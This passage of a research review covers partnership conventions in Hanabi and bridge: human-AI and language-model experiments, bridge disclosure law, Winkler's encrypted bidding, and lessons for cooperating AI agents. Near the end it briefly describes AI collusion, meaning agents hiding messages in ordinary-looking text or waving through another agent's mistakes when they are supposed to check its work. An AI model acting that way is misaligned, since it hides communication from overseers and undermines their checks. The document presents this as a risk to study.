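- **Full** does the same, and also treats the person's hints as requests to play or discard.

For the cards people played, the table compares actual failures with those expected from literal information alone.

| Agent | Expected failures | Actual failures | Hinted cards that were playable |
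|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 43.5% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 59.3% |
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 57.4% |

When people played a card straight after a hint, the play failed 31% of the time with Outer and about 8% with the other two agents, even though Outer's hints ruled out a slightly larger share of the possible cards in a person's hand. People probably took a hint as advice to play, which was often wrong with Outer. Of the 64 people who played with both Outer and Intentional, 58 did better with Intentional relative to the literal expectation, so the difference is not just due to different people playing with each agent.

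People may also have inferred messages that the agents did not send. When people played a card that no hint had pointed out, they failed 84% of the time with these agents, compared with an expected 72%. In human pairs on hanab.live, such plays failed 22% of the time, compared with an expected 69%. This evidence is weaker because some of the failures with agents may have been last-minute gambles, and the two groups came from different sites.

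It is harder to tell how well agents read people. Full's own plays failed 15% of the time, compared with an expected 32%, which suggests that it inferred more from people's hints than their literal content. Outer and Intentional almost never played a card unless they were certain of it. If Ben had been either of them, he would have ignored Ann's red hint, and Ann might well have concluded that hinting was pointless.

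Hu and colleagues report that one version of their Other-Play agent tended to use colour hints to tell its partner to save a card, or to prepare for a rank hint. Players on hanab.live usually treat a colour hint as a sign that the card is playable. A person with that habit would play cards the agent wanted saved, and the agent might save cards the person wanted played. This mismatch could also explain why experienced players disliked Other-Play more than novices did, since novices had fewer habits that conflicted with the agent's.

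The evidence that people stop signalling is only anecdotal. Siu and colleagues report that when participants found Other-Play undemanding, it was often because they had given up on working with it in frustration. Earlier misunderstandings probably led them to give up, but giving up would make the partnership worse still, because even an agent that could read good hints would no longer receive them.

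Researchers could separate the three explanations with measurements like these:

| Explanation | What to measure | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The person misreads the agent | After each of the agent's hints, ask which cards the person now thinks are playable | The person is confident but often wrong |
| The agent misreads the person | Show the person's hints, in the same positions, to experienced human players | They respond correctly where the agent does not |
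| The person stops signalling | Track how often the person's hints point to playable cards from game to game | The rate falls with this agent and recovers with a new partner |

The last measurement requires people to change partners. Fukushima and colleagues recommend such designs because recorded games alone cannot show why a play succeeded. Ideally, people would not know when their partner had changed, since they might try harder if they expected the new one to be better.

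The instruction that helped people in Hu and Sadigh's trial told them how the agent would respond to their hints, but it also gave them a clue to what the agent's own hints meant. Another useful test would explain these two parts of the agent's convention separately, telling one group only how to interpret the agent's hints and another only how the agent interprets theirs. Comparing the groups' scores would show which misunderstanding loses more points.

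## Do language models make better partners?

Most of the agents discussed so far learned Hanabi by playing it or by copying recorded games. A large language model is first trained on text, which probably includes Hanabi rulebooks, strategy guides and forum arguments, as well as many conversations in which people mean more than they say. It may therefore have already learned many human conventions and be able to cooperate with a stranger without practice games.

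A model's good score with copies of itself would not confirm this hypothesis, because a team can do well on literal hints alone. Success with a convention that is hard to learn without people, such as the finesse, would be better evidence. Fukushima and Puphal found that no level of Off-Belief agent learned to use hints that point to a card other than the ones they touch, and that people's advantage over those agents lies mostly in using such hints. A model that reliably played the right unhinted card would probably have learned the convention from human text. The hypothesis would be less plausible if models from different companies interpreted the same hint differently, or if a model cooperated well only after reading a description of its partner's conventions.

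### Scores in teams of copies

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models, most of them from 2025. Each model played in teams of two to five copies of itself, ten games at each team size. Nearly every model played the same shuffles.

The experiments used three kinds of prompt. "Watson" describes the current position, including what hints have directly told each player. "Sherlock" adds the colours and ranks that each card could still have, some general strategy, and an instruction to work out probabilities step by step. If a hint points out one red card, Watson includes only the fact that this card is red, while Sherlock also includes the fact that the player's other cards are not. "Mycroft" leaves out these deductions and instead has the model write its own notes on every turn, which are included in the next prompt.

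With Watson, models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, generally averaged more than 13 points out of 25, while the other models generally averaged less than 10. With Sherlock, the best models averaged about 15 to 18. All but one of the models that don't reason at length scored lower with Sherlock than with Watson, often because they ran out of lives earlier.

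Specialist agents average more than 23 points in self-play. To compare language models with people, Ramesh and colleagues collected 80,699 games that players had logged on the website BoardGameGeek. The best language models scored near the lower quartile of those games, so about three-quarters of the human games scored higher.

These scores provide little evidence about whether the models use conventions. Level-1 Off-Belief agents use almost only literal information and still average nearly 21 points with two players, so a team can reach 15 to 18 without any conventions. The Watson prompt also tells models to prioritize cards they *know* are playable, which discourages the kind of inference Ben made from Ann's red hint.

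Results also depend heavily on the test set-up. An earlier benchmark, SPIN-Bench, reported an average score of 6 for DeepSeek-R1 in two-player games, whereas Ramesh and colleagues measured 14.2 with a simple prompt.

### Mixed teams and a small trained model

The researchers put one copy of Grok-3-mini in teams of o4-mini to see how different models play together. With the Mycroft prompt, teams made up only of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams made up only of o4-mini averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored between the two, averaging about 1.7 points more than the o4-mini teams.

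This result looks much better than the collapse of self-trained Hanabi agents with unfamiliar partners, but it comes from only one pair of models. The models may share human conventions, or they may both interpret hints so literally that they have few conventions that could conflict. Level-1 Off-Belief agents also lose almost nothing when they change partners.

Training on Hanabi can improve a language model quickly. Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 6,000 positions from games played by o3. As rewards, they used ratings that a language model had given the possible moves in each position. In games with new shuffles, Qwen's average score rose from 4.8 to 12.3 with Sherlock and from 1.7 to 8.3 with Mycroft.

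A standard reinforcement learner with no prior training never averaged more than 8.8 during 64,000 training games per team size. General training on text evidently gives a model a useful start, but the comparison doesn't show whether it teaches conventions or only how to follow rules and count cards.

The trained model also improved at another cooperative game, in which ten copies of it guess numbers that must add up to a hidden target. The copies can't see each other's guesses. They learn only whether the total is too high or too low. In two sets of 200 games, the success rate rose from about 61% to about 72%. The partners were again copies of the same model, so the result doesn't show that the model became a better partner for strangers.

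### Memory, card reasoning and partner modelling

A language model can lose a life in Hanabi because it lost track of an earlier hint, reasoned badly about the cards, or misjudged what its partner meant. All three errors lower the score, but only the third is a failure of convention.

Memory is the easiest to test, because researchers can compare the prompt that supplies the deductions with the one that makes models keep their own notes. Without the supplied deductions, o3's average fell by about 1.2 points and Grok-3-mini's by 2.1, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost about 3.7. When o4-mini compared the notes with the true position, it rated Grok-3-mini's at 0.46 out of 1 and its own at 0.25. The exact ratings deserve little weight because o4-mini was judging itself, but they are consistent with Grok-3-mini's smaller drop in score.

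Some mistakes involved only the cards. With the green stack at 2, one model played a green 5 because it expected to gain three points, although the prompt said that cards must be played in order. Extra information did not always help. In ten five-player games with the same shuffle, Grok-3-mini averaged 14.5 points with SPIN-Bench's prompt and 15.4 without the prompt's list of each card's possible identities. The gap may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the model used the list well.

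Before it was trained on games by o3 and Grok-3-mini, Qwen3-4B also made a clear mistake about what its partner could know. At the start of a game, when any 1 is playable, it saw a yellow 1 in its partner's hand. It reasoned that a hint would be redundant because the partner already knew about the card, but Hanabi players can't see their own cards. After the training, the model pointed out the partner's 1s, and the partner played one.

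Telling a model to think harder about intentions can make it play worse. Ramesh and colleagues had several copies of Grok-3-mini advise another copy on each move, and asked one of them to infer what teammates had meant by their earlier moves. In two-player games this led to one score of 23 and several below 10, so they removed that adviser.

Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-HANABI*, tried to measure partner modelling directly. They tested 14 models in five-player teams, with 30 to 50 games per model. Each time a player gave a hint, it wrote down its reason and predicted how the recipient would interpret the hint. The recipient wrote down its actual interpretation. After the game, another language model scored two comparisons:

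| Comparison | What it measures | Correlation with game score |
|---|---|---|
| The reason for the hint and the recipient's interpretation | How well the recipient understood the hint | 0.76 |
| The predicted interpretation and the actual one | How well the hint-giver anticipated the recipient | 0.58 |

Models were better at interpreting hints than at predicting how others would interpret them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 87 out of 100 on the first and 68 on the second. Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner matters more for cooperation than predicting the partner's interpretation. But with only 14 models, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance. More capable models may also do better at both the game and the written explanations, without one causing the other.

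Models can understand hints and still play badly. Llama-3.3-70B scored 82 for interpreting hints and QwQ-32B scored 84, but their game scores were 7 and 28 out of 100. *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (2026) tested weak and strong models on simple positions, such as one that called for trusting a hint and playing the card. Both groups did so well that extra information about players' beliefs could not improve their results. Much of the difficulty seems to come from combining such inferences with everything else over a whole game.

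### Scores that can't be compared

Ramesh and colleagues let a team keep its points after it loses its last life, while Dizdarević and colleagues give that team zero. *LLM-HANABI* reports scores out of 100, so DeepSeek-R1's average of 30 equals 7.5 out of 25.

The zero-score rule matters most for teams that often fail. Fukushima and colleagues scored the same two-player games both ways:

| Team | Zero after the third mistake | Points kept |
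|---|---|---|
| Two people | 18.5 | 20.3 |
| Two rule-based programs | 10.7 | 11.7 |
| A person and a rule-based program | 7.2 | 12.1 |

Mixed pairs of people and programs lost all their lives in 57% of games. Their average score differed by almost five points between the two rules, and they scored below the pairs of programs under one rule and slightly above them under the other.

### DeepSeek-R1 with human proxies

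In 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 with their human proxies, the programs trained on games by H-Group players. One prompt gave only the current position, and the other also described the H-Group's conventions.

| Team size | Conventions described? | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players | No | 5.43 | 0 |
| Two players | Yes | 9.91 | 0 |
| Three players | No | 14.38 | 18 |
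| Three players | Yes | 14.62 | 18 |

The gap between the 5.43 and the 14.2 that DeepSeek-R1 averaged with its own copy doesn't measure the effect of changing partners, because the scoring rules and prompts also differed. Unfamiliar conventions may not explain the whole gap.

DeepSeek-R1's average two-player score was 4.48 points higher with a description of the H-Group's conventions. Each average comes from only 100 games, but its standard error can't exceed 1.25 points, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. This counts against the strong form of the hypothesis, because the description should not have helped so much if DeepSeek-R1 had already been using the conventions. It may have known some of them without realising that its partner was using them.

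Even with the description, the median two-player score was zero, so the team lost all its lives in at least half its games. The overall average was 9.91, so the remaining games must have averaged at least 19.8 points, and the partnership seems to have worked well in those. Level-4 Off-Belief agents, which had no description of human conventions, averaged 21.04 with the same proxies.

With three players, the description made no clear difference, and DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as the best agent trained on 1,000 human games, an agent that averaged 14.03. It is unclear why the model did so much better in larger teams.

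### When each model has its own "natural" convention

A model that has learned about many human conventions still has to judge which of them its partner is using. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with nine small games. One was the cat-and-dog game, in which Alice can either signal to Bob with a lamp or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that he sees the animal. The researchers told the models in the prompts that their partners had been developed independently.

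Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote, "There is no inherent reason to prefer one over the other," but still chose "light on" to mean cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the natural meaning to be dog. The pair lost 10 points, although removing the barrier would have guaranteed them 5. Gemini used its convention so consistently that it did well when paired with a copy of itself, much like a self-trained Hanabi agent.

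Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy did not help. GPT-5.2 removed the barrier about 75% of the time without this information, but only about 5% of the time with it. Instead, it turned the lamp on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could not use the lamp to work out which animal it was.

More capable models did not reliably solve the problem. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the barrier, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the lamp on every time. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the barrier more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

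The same problem appeared in a smaller version of Hanabi. Most failures came from partners assuming different conventions. A common mismatch involved the "Good Touch Principle", which the models had evidently learned from people and which says that players only point out cards the team will eventually play. Suppose that every stack except green has started and Ann points out a single 1 in Ben's hand. Under this principle, the card must be the green 1, because the team no longer needs the other 1s. But the principle helps only if both partners follow it. If Ben does and Ann doesn't, he may play a useless 1 and lose a life.

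Hayler and colleagues also found cases where shared human associations helped. In Hint–Guess, where players match features of a hint to features of the possible answers, language models did about as well as people and used the same strategies. In another test, each model wrote a program to play a signalling game with two equally good conventions. The programs nearly always matched because they paired the letters A and C with the numbers 1 and 2 in order. Agents trained through play alone can't use the order of the alphabet, so they would have chosen a safe option with a lower score.

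But such cues can also mislead. When the researchers changed the payoffs so that the reverse pairing was best, some programs still followed the alphabet while others chose the higher score, so they failed to coordinate. Alphabetical order also depends on the language. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Giving models a short written principle, to avoid any signal that could be replaced by an equivalent one, reduced these failures. With it, they consistently removed the barrier in the cat-and-dog game. The principle lowered the failure rate in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But in games where partners had to develop a convention as they played, it made models too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option.

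### How groups of models settle on a convention

Language models can also develop conventions through repeated contact. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) studied this with a naming game. In each round, two members of a group each choose a name from a shared list and succeed if their choices match. They remember recent rounds but can't see the whole group. Groups of copies of one model settled on a single name without central instruction.

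The choice was often far from random. Given the letters Q and M, the groups settled on M in all 40 runs. They also chose X over Y and Alice over Bob every time. The split between F and J was 24 to 16, which could easily be chance.

A shared bias can therefore settle a choice that the payoffs leave open, as a focal point does for people. It could help two strangers built on the same model, but may not help if their models differ. Given a list of ten names, individual copies of Llama 3 and 3.1 clearly preferred some names, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no significant preferences.

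In all but one of the models tested, groups that had agreed on a convention kept to it entirely unless some members were committed to an alternative. A large enough committed minority could overturn even a strongly favoured name such as M. These groups had many rounds to reach agreement, whereas a Hanabi player paired with a stranger may lose all three lives before the two agree on what a single hint means.

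### Newer models, bridge and people

Most of the full-game Hanabi scores above come from models released in 2025. The much stronger models available by December 2026 might make far fewer mistakes of memory and card reasoning. There is less reason to assume that they also choose compatible conventions, because Hayler and colleagues got mixed results with newer models in the cat-and-dog game.

There is even less evidence for bridge. In September 2026, Li and colleagues tested programs written by a language model rather than the model's own bidding. Bridge would be a useful test because its bidding systems have names and published descriptions. Researchers could tell a model only that its partner plays Standard American Yellow Card, then repeat the same deals with the full system notes in the prompt. A large improvement with the notes would suggest that the model knew too little about the system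 or failed to apply what it knew.

DeepSeek-R1's games with the proxies were the closest any of these language models came to playing with people. A proxy can't explain a hint or ask what one meant, and it doesn't get frustrated and stop signalling, as some people did with Other-Play. A language model could discuss conventions with a human partner before the game, which none of the self-trained Hanabi agents could do, but these tests did not include such a discussion.

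## How does bridge keep partnership agreements open to opponents?

Bridge partners can discuss their conventions for as long as they like before a game, but they must let their opponents know what they have agreed, so private conventions are not allowed in competition. They must also disclose habits they never discussed but picked up by playing together, which is how self-trained programs acquire theirs.

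The rules are in *The Laws of Duplicate Bridge 2017* (World Bridge Federation, 2017). The federation revised two of these laws from January 2024 (*Changes to the 2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge*, World Bridge Federation, 2023). It had already invited suggestions for a new edition in *The Laws of Duplicate Bridge 2027* (World Bridge Federation, 2022), but it still listed the 2017 edition among its regulations ahead of its August 2026 championships.

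### What partners have to disclose

Law 40, reproduced in *Partnership Understandings* by the Polish bridge union (PZBS), covers agreements that partners reach "explicitly in discussion or implicitly through mutual experience". Suppose South has often opened 1♠ with four spades, although the pair's notes require five. If North has come to expect this, the pair has an understanding and must disclose it, even if they have never discussed it.

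Before play, each pair summarises its agreements on a *system card*, also called a convention card. Opponents may read it before the auction and whenever it is their turn to call or play. The pair normally may not look at its own card until the deal is over, because the laws don't allow players memory aids.

During the auction, players *alert* their opponents to calls that may need explaining. Under the European Bridge League's *Alerting Policy*, these include conventional bids such as Stayman. When no screen separates the partners, players don't alert doubles or most calls at the four level and above. Under the policy, players at this level of competition are expected to largely protect themselves, so it's risky to assume that a call without an alert is natural.

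Opponents can also ask about an agreement when it is their turn. If East asks about South's 2♣, North answers, because East has a right to know the agreement but not what South holds. If South answered, North would also learn what South meant.

In bridge, opponents may ask what a bid means. They may also ask about relevant calls the player could have made but didn't, and what that choice implies under the pair's agreements. For example, when North replies 2♠ to Stayman, a bid that asks about four-card majors, East can find out that North would have bid 2♥ with four hearts.

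Players don't have to explain inferences that rest on general bridge knowledge, but they can't avoid a difficult question just by saying they have no agreement. *Partnership Agreements*, a collection of rulings and guidance, includes English advice from 2004 that this answer is often inadequate and that players should describe the general principles they follow in similar situations.

### When the explanation is wrong

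Suppose North opens 1NT and South, who has long diamonds, bids 2♦. North tells East that the bid shows five hearts. The ruling depends on what the pair had agreed:

| The pair's agreement about 2♦ | The mistake | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| It shows hearts | South forgot the agreement | No offence, and the result stands |
| It shows diamonds | North explained it wrongly | An offence, and the score changes if it harmed East and West |
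| None | North described an agreement that did not exist | An offence, and the score changes if it harmed East and West |

In all three cases, East hears the same explanation, and it is wrong about South's hand. But the law protects East only against an explanation that misstates the partnership's agreement. The tournament director, who makes the ruling, must presume that the explanation was wrong unless there is evidence that South misbid. A detailed system card can provide that evidence.

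If the mistake is discovered during the auction, East can change a call that the false explanation may have influenced, as long as West has not called since. If it's too late for that, the director adjusts the score to reflect what would probably have happened with a correct explanation. In the third case, the correct explanation would have been that the pair had no agreement.

South has heard North's answer and knows that North has misunderstood the bid. South must carefully avoid using this knowledge, because partners may inform each other only through their calls and plays. South can't correct North during the auction. If the explanation was wrong, South corrects it after the final pass, or after the play if the pair is defending.

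### Legal surprises

A player may also mislead everyone on purpose with a *psychic call*, which grossly misstates the strength of a hand or the length of a suit. For example, a player with almost no points and two spades might open 1♠. Psychic calls are legal if partner has no more reason to expect them than the opponents do. If a player makes them repeatedly, partner learns to expect them, and this becomes an understanding that the pair must disclose.

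Under *Psychic Bidding* (World Bridge Federation, 2023), a partnership has an understanding about psychic calls once they are frequent enough for partner to take the possibility into account, whether or not partner does so.

This test would be hard for pairs of identical programs to pass. Suppose that in every 1,000 deals, a learned bidder opens 1♠ 100 times with a normal hand and five times as a bluff. One in 21 of its 1♠ openings is then a bluff. Even if the program bluffs at random, so nobody can tell which openings are false, its partner has learned in training how often it bluffs. The opponents don't know this, so the pair has an undisclosed understanding.

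Disclosing the habit might not make it legal. The federation allows pairs to depart from their system in predictable ways if they describe the departures on their card, but it prohibits explicit agreements to expect psychic calls. It isn't obvious which rule applies to a habit that two copies of a program learned together.

### Why some disclosed systems are still restricted

Opponents who understand a bid may still not know how to respond to it. Experienced pairs have agreed what their own calls mean after an ordinary 1♠ opening. If an opening could show either of two suits, they need to agree beforehand what a double means, which bids are natural, and how to ask about the opener's actual suit, because they can't discuss these things during the auction.

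The federation therefore limits which systems pairs can use. According to *The WBF Systems Policy 2023* (World Bridge Federation, 2023), one aim is to let people play against different systems without a material disadvantage compared with pairs who know those systems better. The policy restricts two groups of methods in particular:

- **Highly Unusual Methods (HUM).** These include systems in which a player passes at the start of the auction with a hand good enough to open, or opens at the one level with a hand weaker than a pass would show.
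- **Brown Sticker methods.** These include most opening bids from 2♣ to 3♠ that may be weak and do not promise at least four cards in a known suit.

| World events in the 2023 policy | HUM systems | Brown Sticker methods |
|---|---|---|
| Main team championships | Knockout stages only | Knockout stages only |
| Zonal championships and some other stages | No | Up to three per pair |
| All other events | No | No |

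A pair with a HUM system must file the whole system in English before the championship. Its team usually has to name its line-up first, so the opponents can choose which pair will face the unusual system. Opponents can also write down a defence of up to 50 words and consult it during the auction.

The policy now has a 2024 version, but the same categories are still in use. The World Bridge Federation's *Systems Information* page for the 19th world youth teams championships bans both groups of methods in the under-21 and under-16 events. It allows up to three Brown Sticker methods per pair in the knockout stages for older players.

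The best argument for these limits is that opponents have little time to prepare. A pair may have spent hundreds of hours on its system, while its opponents might face it for only a few deals. Without limits, a pair could win because its system was unfamiliar, even if that system would do no better than an ordinary one against prepared opponents. Other pairs would also have to prepare for many systems they might never face. The rules partly account for this by allowing more in long team matches than in short ones. An official at the event can also reclassify a system if opponents could not reasonably prepare an adequate defence in time.

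However, a ban can keep a good idea unfamiliar. Players have little reason to study a system they can rarely use or meet, and its unfamiliarity then seems to justify the ban. The boundaries also depend partly on history. The World Bridge Federation's *WBF Systems Policy* specifically exempts the Multi from the Brown Sticker category, even though this 2♦ opening, which can show a weak hand with either long hearts or long spades, does not promise a known suit. According to the policy page, opponents have not been allowed a written defence against the Multi since January 2025, presumably because serious players now know how to defend against it.

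The European Bridge League's *EBL Systems Policy* (2026) describes a similar balance between a fair chance for all competitors and "proper consideration to progress and innovation". Researchers could judge a restricted system by testing it against the same opponents before and after those opponents have studied it. If most of its advantage disappears, the system was winning mainly because it was unfamiliar. If the advantage remains, the system is probably better, and the case for banning it from long matches is weak. Programs would make this test much easier to run, because researchers could train the opponents against the new system for as long as necessary. The test would also help show how much learned bidders gained from confusing WBridge5.

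### A disclosed rule with a hidden message

Disclosure has another limit, which the mathematician Peter Winkler explored in articles from the early 1980s. Partners can fully explain a convention to their opponents and still send a message the opponents can't read, by letting their own cards determine what a bid means. The receiver of a Hanabi hat code also uses cards that not everyone can see to decode a message.

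In one example from Winkler's *Cryptological Techniques in Bidding and Defence*, North opens 1♠ and South bids 3NT. By agreement, South's bid shows support for spades and either the ace or the king of spades, but not both. If North has the other, both partners know who holds which, while their opponents know only that each partner has one.

This shared knowledge is the *key*. Suppose North is interested in a contract for twelve tricks and next bids 4♦. The bid is about *control* of diamonds, which means a holding such as the ace or king that stops the opponents from quickly taking two diamond tricks. Its meaning depends on the key:

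| North's top spade | Meaning of 4♦ |
|---|---|
| King | "I have control of diamonds" |
| Ace | "I do not have control of diamonds" |

South can work out which top spade North must have, and so knows which meaning applies. South then bids 4♠, everyone passes, and East has to lead the first card, holding ♠98 ♥K63 ♦K864 ♣J764. The two deals below, adapted from Winkler's, both fit the auction.

| | North | South | Best suit for East to lead |
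|---|---|---|---|
| Deal 1 | ♠AQ764 ♥Q5 ♦J9 ♣AQ82 | ♠K532 ♥AJ984 ♦Q5 ♣K3 | Diamonds |
| Deal 2 | ♠KQ764 ♥J5 ♦AQ72 ♣Q3 | ♠A532 ♥Q4 ♦J3 ♣AK982 | Hearts |

In the first deal, East and West can take two diamond tricks immediately, but if East leads a heart, North can later discard the losing diamonds. In the second deal, they can take two heart tricks, but a diamond lead gives North time to discard the losing hearts.

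East can ask as many questions about North's 4♦ bid as the law allows and receive complete answers without learning whether North controls diamonds. Suppose the bid shows either the king of spades with diamond control or the ace of spades without it. Suppose also that North controls diamonds in 60 of every 100 hands, and is equally likely to have the ace or king of spades whether or not North controls diamonds. Of the 50 hands with the king, 30 have diamond control, and of the 50 with the ace, 20 lack it. North therefore bids 4♦ with 50 hands and controls diamonds in 30 of them, which is 60%, the same as before the bid.

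Winkler argues that the laws do not require players to reveal what they deduce from their own cards. If South holds three aces and North shows one, South knows which ace North has, and nobody expects South to tell the opponents. Encryption differs because it creates such private knowledge on purpose and then uses it to hide something else. The partnership gains nothing from encryption if East guesses correctly. Fischer and Wright (1993) took up the idea in computer science, using randomly dealt cards as a source of secret keys.

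If partners instead took their key from outside the current deal, by reversing the meaning of 4♦ on dates they had secretly chosen, the opponents would not know the full agreement. Law 40 also requires the information partners exchange to come from the calls, plays and conditions of the current deal.

Regulators treat encryption differently in bidding and in card play. *WBF Systems Policy 2000* (World Bridge Federation, 2000) already banned encrypted signals between defenders, because the declarer lacks the key needed to read them. The European Bridge League's 2026 policy keeps this ban but has no similar rule for bidding.

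In a bridge forum thread, *Encrypted bidding* (DinDIP, 2010), a European tournament director said that encrypted bidding was legal in England and, as he read the rules, in world and European events. Another player had tried it in England and found it of little use because the partners seldom ended up with a shared key. National rules may be stricter, and the publisher of Winkler's *Bridge at the Enigma Club* warns that the book's methods are illegal in many places.

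The bidding programs that researchers have tested had little reason to discover encryption, because under double-dummy scoring they gain nothing by hiding information from the player who leads. A program trained on complete deals, including the card play, would have a reason to learn encryption.

### How robots explain their bids

On Bridge Base Online, people can click on one of GIB's calls to see a short description, such as a range of points and the number of cards in a suit. These descriptions come from GIB's written bidding rules. But GIB can override those rules after a search, so it may bid with a hand that doesn't fit the description.

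Ben learned to bid from recorded deals, so it has no equivalent set of rules to quote. According to an early page about the program, it could not alert or explain its calls. A developer could add explanations by matching each call to an existing bidding system or by asking a language model to describe it, but either method might produce a convincing explanation that doesn't match how Ben bids.

To find out, a tester would have to compare the explanation with the program's choices over many hands. Suppose the program describes a 2♦ bid as "five or more hearts". The tester could run two checks in the same position:

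1. **Take 1,000 hands with which the program bids 2♦.** If 900 have five hearts and the other 100 have long spades, the bid has a second meaning that the explanation leaves out.
2. **Take 1,000 hands with five or more hearts.** If the program bids 2♦ with only 400 of them, something else affects its choice. It may pass with weak hands, for example, and its opponents have a right to know that.

Both checks are necessary because the explanation "any hand" would always pass the first one. The 100 exceptions with spades resemble a person's occasional misjudgement if they are isolated errors that partner ignores, but they are part of the agreement if partner's replies are designed to cope with spades.

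A more direct test would compare what partner and opponents can learn from the same auction. Researchers could train one network to predict the bidder's cards from the auction and the program's explanations, and another from the auction and many of the program's earlier auctions. If the second predicted clearly better on new deals, the explanations would be leaving something out. Some of the difference might come from general bridge knowledge, which people don't have to explain. But a program that taught itself to bid learned everything by playing with its partner, so it's hard to say which of its inferences are general knowledge.

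Having to explain its agreements would also limit how a program could learn and search. Under the 2023 world policy, an agreement added after the filing deadline normally takes effect on the second day after the other teams hear about it, and pairs can't add new Brown Sticker methods after the deadline at all. A program that changed its bidding after every deal would break this rule, so its developers would have to stop its training before the event. The program also couldn't use a method like SPARTA's joint search unless its opponents had the partners' shared random numbers too.

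Lockhart and colleagues' compatible agent kept to Standard American Yellow Card and differed from WBridge5 only in judgement, so its methods would be much easier to disclose than those of a program that invented its own system. Law 40 requires partners to use the same methods but leaves style and judgement to each player. The agent's developers could therefore start with the published system notes and use the two checks to find where its bidding departs from them.

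## What carries over to AI agents working with people and other models?

An AI agent that shares a job with people or other agents also has to work out what its partners mean from what they do. If a colleague leaves a file half edited, a coding agent may infer that the colleague is coming back to it, much as Ben inferred something from Ann's red hint. Agents that train together can also develop private conventions. But unlike card partners, partners at work can usually ask each other questions. They may also want different things, their tasks are open-ended, and partners come and go mid-job. These differences limit how far the results from bridge and Hanabi apply, and some of them make private conventions harder to notice.

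### What the games isolate

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) that problems of cooperation, from driving in traffic to preparing for a pandemic, share a structure. Part of that structure is *common ground*, the background knowledge that lets one partner interpret another's message. Partners need it even when they want the same thing and can send unlimited messages. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that common ground may be hardest to build between people and machines. They include Hanabi among the games for studying it because its moves carry messages.

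The gap between self-play and cross-play also appears outside card games. In a simulated steering task described in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026), agents learned to send each other signals about where a goal was and which way to turn. They succeeded 98% of the time with the partners they had trained with, but only 14% with partners from other training runs. The signals carried information about the goal, but agents from other runs could not interpret them.

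This supports the view that the games isolate a general problem, though only one of several. Dafoe and colleagues treat games of pure common interest as one end of a range and call for more research on partners whose interests partly conflict.

### Where work differs from a card game

Hanabi players cannot ask what a hint means, but at work one question may settle something that would take many games of Hanabi to figure out. Some decisions leave no time for a question, though, and people ask only when they notice that something is unclear. A Hanabi player knows that a red hint can mean several things, whereas a familiar word such as "urgent" seems to need no explanation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) makes a similar point that agents that can talk freely still have to recognise what they need to coordinate on.

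In Hanabi, nobody gains by misleading a partner, and both Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning rely on that. An agent buying for one company and an agent selling for another both want a deal, but at different prices. Each may have a reason to deceive the other, so each must judge whether a message is true as well as what it means.

Agents can also cooperate when they shouldn't. Hammond and colleagues use *collusion* to mean unwanted cooperation between AI systems, such as two pricing programs that keep prices high, or an agent that lets mistakes pass when it is supposed to check another agent's work. They expect partners with the same goal to coordinate better as AI improves, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse. Most Hanabi research aims to help partners understand each other, which would also make collusion easier. Agents might deliberately hide messages in ordinary-looking text,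 and tests for accidental private conventions may miss these messages.

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries and cross-play needs a score, but a team that writes software or plans an event may have neither. A project can also go badly for many reasons besides misunderstanding. And an agent may use a private meaning only once in several months because the situation that calls for it is rare.

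The Hanabi trials kept the same partners for a whole game. But in a long project, a new employee may take over halfway, or a company may update one of its agents but not the other. Partners can then stop sharing a convention even though the words in their messages stay the same.

### Does ordinary language remove the problem?

Language models already share a human language. If one agent writes "I will edit the introduction", another can leave it alone without needing a private signal. This may be partly why the mixed Hanabi teams tested by Ramesh and colleagues held up, although the models still played differently when given the same instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until it had lost two lives, while Grok-3-mini consistently avoided losing any.

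Agents don't always develop private agreements either. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), 45 pairs of agents successfully described images to each other without forming the partner-specific names that people develop. But a session ended at the first error, and agents referred to each image only 1.72 times on average, so they had little opportunity to develop such names.

People and AI can misunderstand each other even when they use plain English. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had partners take turns describing abstract figures made of simple shapes, so that the other partner could pick the right one from a grid of ten. Each pair played 50 rounds and saw the correct answer after each round. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5, and people were not told whether their partner was human.

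| Pair | Correct in first ten rounds | Correct in last ten | Words per description in last ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | About 30 |

People mostly compared the figures to things, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 relied more on describing the shapes. Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use short comparisons too. Messages in mixed pairs became as short as those between people, and accuracy rose a little but stayed well below that of human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 identified the figures almost perfectly, so the figures were not too hard for it. The researchers suggest that partners also need similar ways of interpreting what they see. They ran GPT-5 with low reasoning effort in October 2025, so newer models may do better.

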